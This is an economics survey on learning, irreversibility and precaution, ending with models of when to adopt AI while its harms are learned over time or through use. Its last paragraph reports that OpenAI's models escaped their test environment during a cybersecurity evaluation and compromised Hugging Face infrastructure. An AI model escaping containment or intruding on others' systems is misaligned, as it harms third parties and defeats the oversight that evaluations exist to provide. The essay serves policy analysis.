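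The cost of one more unit of *a* is proportional to κ^(1−1/ε), where ε is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, or willingness to shift consumption over time. Better information raises this cost if ε is above 1 and lowers it if ε is below 1. Risk aversion affects the size of κ but not whether *a* rises or falls. This agrees with what Narain and colleagues found when they simulated Epstein's saving model. The threshold of 1 in Gollier and colleagues' first proposition therefore seems to reflect preferences about time at least as much as preferences about risk, and an extremely risk-averse society could still respond to the prospect of learning by taking more precaution.

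### When society cannot change its exposure

In this model, prudence makes society consume less now only because news changes how much risk society will take. If the size of the risk is fixed, prudence has the opposite effect. *Optimal consumption and the timing of the resolution of uncertainty* (Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Treich, 2003) shows that prudent people who face an income risk they cannot change save less if they expect to learn their income sooner, provided the interest rate just offsets their impatience or their risk tolerance is linear.

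Suppose someone with logarithmic utility spends a sum over three periods. The sum is equally likely to be 6 or 12, and they neither earn interest nor discount the future. If they learn the sum only before the last period, they should spend 2.31 in the first period. If they learn it before the second, they should spend 2.54. Learning earlier lets them spread the good or bad surprise over two periods instead of one, so the future is less risky and they need a smaller reserve.

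With the same logarithmic utility, learning had no effect on precaution with the toxic product. A society can consume more of a product after a good test result, but an heir cannot respond to good news by inheriting more. When exposure is fixed, as it is for the heir, both the gain from adjusting it and the extra variability that comes with adjusting it disappear, leaving only the relief of finding out in time. Prudence alone therefore does not show whether learning will justify more or less precaution, even when the utility function is known exactly.

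### When the losses are the evidence

In the models so far, the signal came from research, so society could receive it without suffering harm. Gollier (2002), in *Optimal prevention of unknown risks*, argues that people more often learn about a danger by observing its victims. They learned how serious the human form of mad cow disease was mainly by counting cases, since biologists had made little apparent progress in explaining it. When he modelled this kind of learning, the test was the reverse of the earlier one.

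In each of two periods, society may suffer a loss whose size it knows but whose probability it doesn't. Each dollar it spends on prevention reduces the loss by *k* dollars, and *k* is low enough that, on average, prevention never saves more than it costs. Society will therefore usually leave part of the loss uncovered. It can also save between periods. Society raises its estimate of the probability if a loss occurs in the first period and lowers it if none occurs. Gollier compares this society with one that is certain the probability equals the first society's average estimate.

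He found that not knowing the probability raises first-period prevention if P/A is below 2 and lowers it if P/A is above 2. (A misprint in his main proposition gives the threshold as 1.) With constant relative risk aversion, P/A is (γ+1)/γ, which is below 2 when γ is above 1, so not knowing the probability then raises first-period prevention. In the toxic product model, a γ above 1 meant that learning justified less precaution.

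The same two effects occur in both models. Leaving a loss uncovered is a bet with a favourable average return, because society saves more on prevention than it expects to lose. If P is below 2A, the marginal utility of wealth falls when this bet becomes more attractive and rises when it becomes less attractive. Research makes the bet more attractive on average because society can adjust to the findings. This lowers marginal utility and encourages consumption now.

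A loss is bad news about the future, so it makes the bet less attractive. This raises the value of an extra dollar just when society has become poorer and already values an extra dollar highly. If no loss occurs, the good news lowers the value of an extra dollar when that value is already low. The first loss therefore does more harm than it would if it carried no news, and society should spend more to reduce it. Gollier (2001), in *Should we beware of the Precautionary Principle?*, compares this to an increase in risk aversion.

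The test reverses because bad news arrives together with a loss. If the news came from research instead, it would be as likely to arrive after a loss as after none, so with constant relative risk aversion it would not change first-period prevention in this model.

The effect can be large. Gollier extended the model to an unlimited number of periods, with γ at 2, an interest rate of 1%, and prevention that reduces the loss by two dollars for every dollar spent. If the probability of a loss is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, society should leave a loss equal to 97% of its wealth uncovered, compared with 104% if it knew the probability was the average, 5.5%. If the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the uncovered loss should be 4.5% of wealth, compared with 50.4% if society knew the probability was the average, 25.5%. In this second case, society should take as much precaution as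 if it knew the probability was 48%.

Gollier regards a γ above 1 as well supported and concludes that his model gives a strong argument for the precautionary principle. This conclusion holds for recurring losses that society sees promptly, but he acknowledges that the model leaves out delayed evidence and accumulation, in which past exposure increases later risk. Both matter for greenhouse gases, and accumulation is central to the toxic product model. So neither model shows what to do about a pollutant that builds up and is understood only through the harm it causes.

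Gollier compares a society that knows the probability of a loss with one that doesn't. When the probability is unknown, a loss in one period makes a loss in the next more likely, whereas losses are independent when it is known. His result therefore measures the effect of a different pattern of losses as well as the chance to learn, unlike a comparison between two societies that face the same risk with different experts.

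### Ambiguity aversion

All of these models assume that society can average over its uncertainty about probabilities. Suppose two equally credible studies put the chance of a loss of 20 at 10% and at 50%, and protection costs 8. The average probability is 30%, so the expected loss is 6, and a society that cares only about averages should go without protection. But many people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961. A society with this preference, known as ambiguity aversion, gives more weight to the more pessimistic study. If it gives that study more than three quarters of the weight, the expected loss exceeds 8 and society should buy the protection.

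*Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, reports Arthur Snow's 2011 result that ambiguity-averse people spend more on reducing both the size and the probability of a loss when the probability is ambiguous, and that this spending rises with their aversion. Millner, Dietz and Heal applied ambiguity aversion to climate change and concluded that it seems likely to provide another argument for strong cuts in emissions. Gollier and Treich (2008), in *Precautionary principle*, list ambiguity aversion alongside the irreversibility effect and the precautionary effect as a possible economic basis for the precautionary principle.

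Henry and Henry (2002), in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*, object that Gollier and colleagues explain precaution by the resolution of uncertainty, when the principle is about uncertainty itself. In their account, a planner fails to take precautions by considering only measures whose effects science can describe with agreed probabilities. For example, a local authority hears uncertain reports about a hazardous building material in a school and does nothing, because the benefit of replacing it is unproven. Without relying on a second period or an expectation of learning more, Henry and Henry show that for a wide class of preferences, ruling out measures in advance because they lack agreed probabilities leads to worse decisions.

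It is less clear that people are consistently averse to ambiguity. In a survey Gollier cites, 266 business owners facing risks from climate change disliked ambiguity when the probability of a loss was small but tended to welcome it when it was large. He also objects to the most extreme form of the theory, in which people consider only the worst credible probability, because someone can nearly always describe a catastrophe that scientists cannot rule out, and because most consumers did not give up beef during the mad cow crisis.

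Ambiguity aversion is harder to combine with learning, because economists disagree about how someone who holds several probabilities at once should revise them after news. As Courbage and colleagues explain, such a person may make a plan and later be unwilling to follow it. In some of these models, extra information can make people worse off. J is then no longer convex in beliefs, and the proofs for linear risk tolerance depend on that convexity. Lange and Treich (2008) discuss the same difficulty in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*. Ambiguity aversion gives a reason for more precaution today whether or not research is coming, but no general result yet shows whether the prospect of that research should strengthen or weaken it.

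*Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* uses a two-period model with irreversibility in which decision-makers differ in how optimistic they are. Precaution is most often the right choice for those in the middle, and it is right more often when research is better at reducing uncertainty. This suggests that greater pessimism does not always add to the case for caution that comes from the prospect of learning.

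## What changes when today's choice affects the chance of an irreversible catastrophe?

In every model so far, society reaches the second period and can use what it has learned, even if it is poorer or the air is more polluted. A large enough catastrophe could leave nobody to use that knowledge.

Let h(a) be the chance that the first choice causes such a catastrophe, and let V be the value of the future to a society that avoids it. (In the earlier proof, V(a) stood for the value of information.) If the catastrophe leaves nothing of value, society maximises

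u(a) + (1 − h(a)) · V

A small increase in exposure, *a*, gains u′(a) but also raises the chance of catastrophe, h. The resulting expected loss is h′(a) · V, where V is the value of everything that would be lost. Now suppose that research findings will arrive before the second choice, whatever society does first. Free information cannot lower V, and useful findings raise it. The same added chance of catastrophe then means a larger expected loss, so society should choose a lower *a*.

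To prove this, let I be the amount by which the research raises V. Only survivors can use the research, so before the first choice it is worth (1 − h(a)) · I, which falls as *a* rises. By De Lara's argument, learning therefore never raises the best *a*. The proof needs no assumption about attitudes to risk or the shape of u.

Suppose that proceeding with an activity gains 10 now but carries a 5% chance of destroying the future, and that waiting is safe. The future is worth 150 without learning and 250 with it.

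| What society will learn | Value of proceeding | Value of waiting | Highest chance of catastrophe worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152.5 | 150 | 6.7% |
| The research findings, whatever it does | 247.5 | 250 | 4% |
| The research findings, but only if it proceeds | 247.5 | 150 | 44% |

Without learning, proceeding is better than waiting by 2.5. If the findings will arrive either way, waiting is better by 2.5, because the expected loss from the 5% chance of catastrophe rises from 7.5 to 12.5.

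The same happens with partial choices. If the gain is 20*a* and the chance of catastrophe is *a*²/10, the best *a* is 100/*V*. Learning therefore lowers the best *a* from 0.67 to 0.40, and the chance of catastrophe from 4.4% to 1.6%.

This effect adds to the extra caution that Fisher and Narain found when the risk depends on exposure, since that caution is justified even if society will learn nothing.

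### When only the risk produces the information

In the last row of the table, the information is worth 95 to a society that proceeds and nothing to one that waits, because only proceeding produces it. The prospect of learning therefore favours proceeding, and by far more than it favoured waiting when the research arrived either way. In that case, proceeding lost only 5% of the information's value.

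In *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, Attanasi and Montesano use "Testing Value" to mean the extra value of information that depends on development. They show that it can make development more attractive even to a risk-neutral decision-maker.

In the example, the prospect of learning favours proceeding once more than 5% of the information's value can come only from proceeding. In general, that share has to exceed the chance of catastrophe. When the chance of catastrophe is low, the survival argument therefore holds only if society can get nearly all of the same information from laboratory work or safer trials.

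### What else the argument assumes

The argument assumes that information is worthless after the catastrophe. If some people survived, research might help them more than it would have helped an undamaged society, as research on a treatment helps most after an epidemic has begun. Learning would then make the catastrophe less bad relative to avoiding it, which would favour exposure to the risk.

The argument also assumes that exposure does not make information more useful to those who survive, but in the quadratic pollution example it does. Increasing *a* from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the value of perfect information by about 1.3%. If emissions could also cause a catastrophe before the second period, learning would favour lower emissions near that point only if the same increase reduced the chance of survival by more than 1.3%. De Lara and Gilotte's condition covers both the effect on the value of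 information and the effect on survival.

Waiting may also risk catastrophe. If it carried a 3% chance of catastrophe in the main example, proceeding would be better by 7 without learning and by 5 with it. Learning would still shift the comparison toward waiting, but not by enough to change the decision. If waiting were the more dangerous choice, learning would shift the comparison toward proceeding.

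Two models of AI development include a risk of irreversible catastrophe that depends on current choices. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) separates state risk, which builds up with time spent at a given level of capability, from step risk, which depends on how far capability advances. Slower development adds state risk because it means more months at each level. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a pause stops the step risk while the state risk continues, though the state risk falls as safety research progresses. In the baseline of each model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% and state risk accounts for half of the cumulative hazard. In these models, a pause protects the value of future research only insofar as it lowers the total risk.

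### Survival as evidence

So far we have assumed that society knows the chance of catastrophe. Suppose instead that the 5% in the example is an average, because the chance is equally likely to be 10% or zero. A society that proceeds and survives learns a little, since survival was more likely if the activity was safe. By Bayes' rule, the probability it assigns to the 10% chance falls only from 50% to 47%.

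In Gollier's model of recurring losses, society could respond both to a loss and to the absence of one. After an irreversible catastrophe, no one is left to respond, so society can learn only from surviving. Survivors are therefore always at least as optimistic as they were before, and society can foresee this. But as long as waiting leaves the same later choices open, society could skip the risk and follow whatever plan it would have followed after surviving, and it would do at least as well. So although survival is evidence about the risk, finding out whether an activity is deadly is never by itself enough reason to try it.

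The chance of survival also affects the value of research. If the chance of catastrophe is h(a, x) when today's choice is a and the true state is x, then the weight of each state in the second period is p(x) · (1 − h(a, x)), the probability that the state is true and society survives.

With perfect information, the survival argument still holds, even if exposure is much more dangerous in some states than in others. A society without information has to choose one *b* for all states, and in most states it loses something compared with the best *b* for that state. Perfect information removes these losses, so its value is their weighted sum under the *b* that minimizes that sum. Raising *a* lowers the weights, which lowers the sum for every *b* and therefore lowers the minimum.

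The argument can fail when information is imperfect. Suppose a technology is 80% likely to be dangerous. In the second period, society can abandon it, which leaves a future worth 100, or expand it, which leaves a future worth 200 if the technology is safe and nothing if it is dangerous. A trial in the first period would gain 7, but if the technology is dangerous, the trial has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves a future worth nothing. Without research, society would abandon the technology whether or not it ran the trial. Skipping the trial is then worth 100, while running it is worth 99, which is the gain of 7 plus a 92% chance of a future worth 100.

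Now suppose that a test with 80% accuracy will report before the second choice. If society skipped the trial, a favourable result lowers the probability of danger to 50%. Expanding is then no better than abandoning, so the test is worth nothing. If society survived the trial, the probability starts at 78% and a favourable result lowers it to 47%. That is low enough to justify expansion, so the test raises the value of the trial by 1.6, to 100.6. The prospect of the test therefore makes the trial worthwhile, despite the trial's 8% chance of catastrophe. Perfect information would be worth 20 with or without the trial, so society should then skip the trial, as before.

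### When a catastrophe may already be under way

Survival is weaker evidence if catastrophes take time to arrive. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) gives the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which may already have passed the point at which it will melt. In the paper's model, a stock such as greenhouse gas or the number of infected people sets off a catastrophe when it passes an unknown threshold. The catastrophe arrives after a random delay, and until then nobody can tell whether it is coming.

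The legacy of the past is the probability that past exposure has already triggered a catastrophe that has yet to arrive. Suppose the legacy is 20% just after a risky step, and a triggered catastrophe takes ten years to arrive on average, with the same chance of arriving each year. Ten years without a catastrophe lower the legacy to about 8%, and twenty lower it to about 3%. A society that increased its exposure recently should therefore worry more than one that reached the same level long ago.

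A larger legacy can justify less caution or more. If reducing the stock would do little to soften the catastrophe, a larger legacy makes further exposure more attractive, because society can at least enjoy the benefits until the catastrophe occurs. In one of their simulations of a pandemic, a planner who gives great weight to the economy stops the growth of infections at 50, on the model's scale, if certain that no catastrophe is under way. This limit rises toward 110 as the planner approaches certainty that one is. In their model of a carbon budget, a large enough legacy can make it best to emit without limit, which makes the catastrophe certain.

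This fatalism follows from the survival formula, because less is at stake if the future may already be lost. In the main example with learning, proceeding becomes the better choice again if there is more than a 20% chance that the future is lost whatever society does.

If reducing the stock would make the catastrophe much less severe, a larger legacy calls for more caution at first. When the pandemic planner gives greater weight to lives, the best policy is a strict lockdown, which the planner relaxes as time passes without a catastrophe. Infections eventually return to their initial level. A larger legacy makes the lockdown longer but does not change their final level.

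Liski and Salanié compare societies that differ in their pasts rather than in how much they expect to learn. They show how the fact that a society has survived so far should affect its next choice, and that the same level of exposure can call for opposite policies depending on how the society reached it.

### When the danger comes after the news

The survival argument also requires that the first choice can cause the catastrophe before society can use the information. Suppose that proceeding still gains 10 and the activity has a 5% chance of being dangerous, but it can cause a catastrophe only in the second period. Society can prevent this by shutting the activity down, at a loss of 20. The future is otherwise worth 150.

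Without learning, society would not shut the activity down, because the cost of 20 exceeds the expected loss of 7.5, and proceeding is worth 152.5. If society will learn whether the activity is dangerous, it will shut it down only when necessary, and proceeding is worth 159. Waiting is worth 150 in both cases. Here the prospect of learning favours exposure, as it did in the example of the product with a treatment, because society can learn of the danger in time to prevent the catastrophe, even though the catastrophe is as irreversible as before.

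The time society needs depends on how fast it can change course. Lorenz, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *Anticipating Climate Threshold Damages*, studied this with a model of the climate and the economy in which warming beyond a known temperature may cause permanent damage. Society learns at a fixed date whether the damage will be severe or zero. In their main case, society crosses the threshold if it will learn nothing.

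If society learns early, it can still avoid the threshold afterwards, so the prospect of learning slightly raises emissions beforehand. If it learns later, it has to emit less beforehand to be able to stop before the threshold. If it learns later still, cutting emissions enough to keep that option open isn't worthwhile, so society crosses the threshold whatever it learns.

The period in which learning gives a strong reason for lower emissions lasts at most a decade. Within it, early cuts can account for about 95% of the value of the information. For learning about ordinary climate damage or how strongly the climate responds, early cuts accounted for less than 2%, in line with Webster's near-zero results. When Lorenz and colleagues limited how fast emissions could change, the period came earlier. If society would stay below the threshold even without learning, expecting to learn can only raise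 emissions, because society could cross the threshold if the news were good.

### Can better information make collapse more likely?

All of these arguments assume that information cannot make the future worse. Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, argues that it can when failure is permanent. In his model, several players share a belief about a hidden state, and at some level of that belief they switch to actions that can cause a collapse, after which nobody receives anything. Kirk judges behaviour by whether the chance of collapse within any finite time tends to zero as the noise in the players' signals vanishes. He concludes that the most precise information gives the lowest chance of survival, and that players who can choose how much to know should choose to know less.

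A bank run shows how this could happen. Suppose depositors believe a bank is 60% likely to be sound, and will withdraw their money, destroying the bank, if that probability falls below 50%. Without news, they leave their money in. But if an audit is equally likely to move their belief to 80% or 40%, the bank has a 50% chance of collapse.

But if the depositors start at 40%, the bank collapses without news, while an audit that moves their belief to 60% or 20% saves it half the time. Better information can therefore raise or lower the chance of collapse. Kirk's general theorem requires the chance of survival to be a concave function of beliefs around the point where behaviour changes, and a sudden drop is not concave. His proof replaces the drop with a bend, but the inequality he assumes makes the bend convex, so better information would help. Reversing the inequality would make the bend concave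 and give his result, but only for risks with that shape.

Kirk's example of a game that cannot survive precise information has a different problem, which is that the game can survive it. Two players earn money only while both continue, and if either withdraws, both get nothing from then on. Neither can gain by withdrawing, so always continuing is an equilibrium however precise the signals are. In a closely related example, he calculates that the chance of collapse in the profitable state tends to 1 as the noise vanishes, but his formula gives a limit of 0.

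He also holds the players' strategies fixed when he compares signals, and measures survival instead of welfare. This matters most in his example of a colonial power that chooses both how much to extract from a colony and how closely to monitor the risk of revolt. Free information cannot lower a single ruler's expected revenue, but it could make revolt more likely, for example if the ruler responded to bad news by extracting as much as possible before losing control.

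Kirk asks how much players should know, not how much risk they should take before they know it. If information did lower the value of the future, the survival formula would justify more exposure, because society would have less to lose. Suppose that in the main example the news would arrive whatever society did, and that harmful reactions to it would reduce the value of the future from 150 to 100. The expected loss from the 5% chance of catastrophe would then be 5 instead of 7.5, and proceeding would be better than waiting by 5 instead of 2.5.

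## Does it matter whether AI's harms show up with time or only with use?

In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, while they and outside experts agreed on safety protocols. Economists then began to model whether a slower rollout is worthwhile if society can learn about the dangers in the meantime. Their answers differ mainly because some assume learning with time, in which information arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology, while others assume learning by use, in which it arrives only if people do.

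### A model of learning with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random, with the same chance each year. Each sector using the new technology at that moment may be unable to switch back to the old one, in which case it suffers the damage permanently. A sector that can switch back does so and escapes the damage.

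Let Q_O and Q_N be what a sector produces with the old and new technologies, which improve at the rates g_O and g_N. D is the damage after a disaster per unit of new-technology output (δ in the paper), and it is at least 1, so a sector does more harm than good once the disaster has happened. Society discounts the future at the rate ρ and cares only about averages. It should use the new technology in a sector if

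Q_N − Q_O > µ · λ · η · [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) · Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, µ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the chance per year that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector is then trapped. The bracket is the loss to a trapped sector, which is everything the old technology would have produced from then on plus the amount by which damage exceeds output.

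Every year without a disaster lowers µ. Meanwhile, the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, and more and more sectors meet the condition, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. A disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average and traps half of the sectors that use the technology. D ranges from 1 to 5. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The two technologies start out equally productive, and the new one improves by either 2.6% or 3.8% a year. Solving the condition for different dates gives the following path, provided no disaster has happened:

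| Year | Chance that a disaster is coming | Sectors using the technology if it improves by 2.6% a year | If it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Full adoption takes 43 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. Adoption of the faster technology starts earlier, after 9 years instead of 18, because it soon produces noticeably more than the old one. It then spreads more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. A permanent loss that starts at this year's output and grows with the technology is worth 71 years of that output at 2.6% growth and 500 years at 3.8%.

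This result depends on damage being proportional to capability. In the paper's *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume a fixed amount of damage instead. Adoption is then much faster, and a technology that improves more quickly should spread sooner. They argue that proportional damage suits AI better, since a system that writes better also produces more convincing disinformation. That seems right for misuse, but it is less obvious for harms such as job losses, which society might be better able to compensate for as it gets richer.

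Firms left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. In the paper's illustration, a firm counts only the square root of the damage, so it treats damage of 4 as 2. All sectors then adopt within about 31 years instead of 43, or 40 instead of 59. A tax on use could correct this if it were set separately for each sector. A uniform tax could delay adoption but not change the order in which sectors adopt, so temporarily banning the technology in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm could help.

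### Does the prospect of learning slow adoption?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption has no effect on how fast society learns, although they write that gradual adoption is best "because this enables greater learning". At 2.6% growth, no sector uses the technology for the first 18 years, yet the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to 9% simply because no disaster has occurred.

They also conclude that irreversible damage makes it "better to wait and learn". But the adoption condition contains only µ, today's belief, and not how µ will change, so the prospect of learning gives no reason to wait. Until a disaster strikes, society can move any sector from one technology to the other at no cost, so using the technology this year affects later years only if the disaster happens this year.

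Suppose researchers will publish a study every year that may raise or lower µ. Expecting these studies would not change today's adoption. If a study brought bad news, society could withdraw the technology from every sector before the disaster, so the study is worth the same whichever technology a sector uses now. Webster described this case, in which information can be very valuable without changing the first choice.

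Suppose a society had nothing to learn because it already knew that the chance of disaster would start at 1% a year and then decline exactly as µ · λ does in the model, perhaps because engineers were steadily improving its defences. It would adopt the technology in the same sectors and at the same dates as the society in the model. Early adoption is low in both societies because the danger is still high and the gain in output still small.

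Learning that has already happened speeds up adoption. If the chance of disaster stayed at 1% a year no matter how long society went without one, adoption at 2.6% growth would begin after 37 years instead of 18, and sectors with D above 3.8 would never adopt.

Society also learns from the disaster itself, which it expects to notice when it happens. At 2.6% growth, a sector with D equal to 2 should adopt after about 29 years. Suppose instead that society faced the same risk but could not tell whether the disaster had happened. In year 30, it would think there was about a 16% chance that the disaster had already happened. The expected damage from using the technology in this sector would be 31% of output, compared with a gain of only 16% over the old technology. Society would wait at least 80 years to adopt. In this example, expecting to notice the disaster is a reason to adopt sooner, because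 society can then withdraw the technology wherever it is not trapped.

The paper therefore gives a good argument for starting slowly, but one based on present danger and the chance of being trapped. The prospect of warnings would be a reason to wait if a sector were trapped as soon as it adopted the technology, because a warning would then help only the sectors that had not yet adopted it. The economist Joshua Gans assumes that adoption traps a sector immediately in his version of the problem, and he also considers the case where warnings come only with use.

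### A model of learning by use

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) argues that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it. In the 2024 draft of the article, he uses a two-period model. Society adopts AI at level *a* in the first period and a₂ in the second, from 0 (no adoption) to 1 (full adoption). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b in each period (b no longer denotes the second choice, as it did earlier). With probability µ, AI is harmful and each unit also does damage d, which is greater than b. The second period counts δ times as much as the first.

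Society does not observe the damage directly before its second choice. If AI is harmful, use in the first period reveals this with probability *a*, so adopting it in a third of the economy gives a one-in-three chance of finding out. There are no false alarms. If no harm appears, the probability that AI is harmful falls to

µ(1 − a)/(1 − µa)

With learning with time, research discovers the harm with a fixed probability r (λ in the paper), whatever society adopts.

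Without any learning, society should adopt AI fully if b is greater than µd and not at all if it is smaller. Gans calls these the optimistic and pessimistic cases. Let K = δµ(d − b). This is what an optimistic society would gain by being certain to discover any harm before it had adopted anything it could not withdraw. The value of information given the first choice is then a fraction of K:

| How society learns | Can it reverse adoption? | Value of information to an optimistic society | Gans's result for adoption now |
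|---|---|---|---|
| With time | Yes | rK | Unchanged |
| With time | No | r(1 − a)K | Lower if optimistic, unchanged if pessimistic |
| By use | Yes | aK | Higher |
| By use | No | a(1 − a)K | Lower if optimistic, higher if pessimistic |

If adoption can be reversed, the value of research doesn't depend on the level of adoption, *a*. If adoption is permanent, research is worth less as *a* rises, which is the irreversibility effect of Arrow, Fisher and Henry. If society learns only by using the technology and can reverse adoption, each additional unit of adoption improves the chance of a discovery, just as drilling improves the chance of finding offshore oil.

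When adoption is permanent and society learns only by use, adopting more makes a discovery more likely but leaves less that society can still protect. The value of information is zero at no adoption and at full adoption, and highest halfway between. An optimistic society, which would otherwise adopt fully, should therefore hold some adoption back, while a pessimistic society, which would otherwise adopt nothing, may have a reason to try some.

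Gans counts adoption as accelerated if learning raises the gain from adopting one more unit. In the reversible case, this higher gain leads only a pessimistic society to adopt more, since an optimistic one would adopt fully anyway.

### The adoption example

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 5 and δ is 0.9. Without learning, society should adopt fully if the chance of harm is below 20% and not at all if it is higher. In the rows on learning with time, research has a 60% chance of discovering the harm.

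| Chance of harm µ | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With time, reversible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With time, irreversible | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By use, reversible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| By use, irreversible | 1 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

In the reversible case with µ = 0.21, full adoption loses 0.05 on average in the first period but reveals for certain whether AI is harmful. There is a 79% chance that it isn't, and society then gains 1 in the second period. If it is harmful, society withdraws it and loses nothing more. The second period is therefore worth 0.71 on average after discounting, so full adoption is worth 0.66 overall, compared with 0 for doing without AI.

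In general, full adoption is worthwhile in this case if

µ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

which is 0.32 in the example. The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 0.46. At a 40% chance of harm, though, society would lose 1 in the first period and expect to gain only 0.54 afterwards.

When adoption is irreversible, society's total expected welfare, as long as it would expand fully after seeing no harm, is

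(a + δ)(b − µd) + a(1 − a)K

The first part is the average gain or loss from adopting *a* now and everything later. The second is the value of stopping in time. Setting the slope to zero gives

a = [b − µd + δµ(d − b)] / [2δµ(d − b)]

With µ at 0.15, b − µd is 0.25 and K is 0.54, so the best *a* is 0.73. Society gives up some benefit now so that it can spare about a quarter of the economy if harm appears. With µ at 0.21, b − µd is −0.05 and K is 0.756, so the best *a* is 0.47. If µ were exactly 0.2, first-period adoption would bring neither a gain nor a loss on average, and society should adopt exactly half, purely for the information. (The draft's formula has b(1 − δµ) in place of δµ(d − b) in the numerator. It would give full adoption at µ = 0.15 and so hide the delay.)

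This formula finds the top of the welfare curve, which may still be below zero for a pessimistic society, so society must also compare the best trial with not adopting at all. A very small trial is useless to such a society because seeing no harm in it would not be reassuring enough to justify expansion. At µ = 0.21, *a* must be above 0.06 before the absence of harm can change the decision. Near µ = 0.23, the best trial and not adopting are equally good, and the best *a* drops abruptly from about 0.41 to zero. The draft puts this switch at about 0.27, but at µ = 0.25 even the best trial, with *a* at 0.36, would lose 0.11 on average.

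Learning by use therefore justifies irreversible adoption by a pessimistic society only when the chance of harm is between 20% and 23%. If society can reverse adoption, the range widens to between 20% and 32%. These figures depend on the assumed benefit and damage, but they show how much the argument for learning by use relies on being able to withdraw the technology.

The model also assumes that society can still act on what it learns after the first period's harm. If early use could cause a catastrophe that nobody survived, the survival argument would count against early use.

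### When research would find some of the harm anyway

Society will usually learn in both ways. Suppose that research has a fixed chance of discovering the harm and that use in the first period then has a probability *a* of revealing any harm that research misses. With irreversible adoption and the same benefits and damages, the best choices are:

| Chance that research discovers the harm | 0% | 30% | 50% | 75% |
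|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best *a* if µ is 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Best *a* if µ is 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

Better research lowers adoption in both rows. Society relies less on using AI to learn about its harms, and uncommitted sectors become more valuable because society is more likely to learn in time to protect them. At µ = 0.21, there is no longer a reason for a trial if research would discover half of the harms.

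If society can reverse adoption, research matters much less. At µ = 0.21, society should still adopt fully unless research alone has more than a 93% chance of discovering the harm. Full adoption loses only 0.05 on average in the first period and is certain to reveal any harm that research would miss.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also combines the two ways of learning. It classifies Acemoglu and Lensman's model as learning by waiting and Gans's as learning by doing. In its own model, what society knows depends on both the scale of the technology and the time that has passed. Unlike the table above, it does not assume that the two sources are independent. A later finding may change how people interpret something they saw when the technology was used on a small scale. A side effect may also need both wide use and several years to become visible, in which case neither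 brief mass use nor long laboratory work will reveal it.

### Which harms fit which kind of learning?

According to Gans, laboratory testing works best when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as it does outside. Drugs, medical treatments and building materials often do, and regulators already require tests of them before sale. He thinks AI used in these fields could go through the same tests.

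Laboratory testing works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot writes a passable school essay, but they can't easily tell in a laboratory whether pupils will stop making an effort once everyone has a chatbot, or whether teachers will find better ways to use it. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once it is widely used. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without deployment.

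Acemoglu and Lensman defend learning with time by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for dangers that come from what a system can do, such as helping someone break into computers, because testers can check for the ability directly. But their example of irreversibility is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even if they turn out to harm learning. That harm would show up mainly among pupils who use the models, so the example seems closer to learning by use with irreversible adoption. In that case, the best choice is often partial adoption, with some schools left out until the results are in.

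Partial adoption can also provide better evidence than full adoption. In Gans's formula, a discovery is most likely when everyone uses the technology. But if every school adopted it in the same year, researchers would have no comparable pupils without it, and would struggle to tell whether a drop in test scores was due to the technology or to something else. This would be a further reason to hold some adoption back, even if the technology were easy to withdraw.

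Laboratory tests can expose people to harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. For some dangerous capabilities, testing is a small amount of use, and its risk should be counted. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that, since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate possible systemic risks. Such a rule makes it more likely that society learns about risks without wide deployment, at least those that evaluators know how to test.

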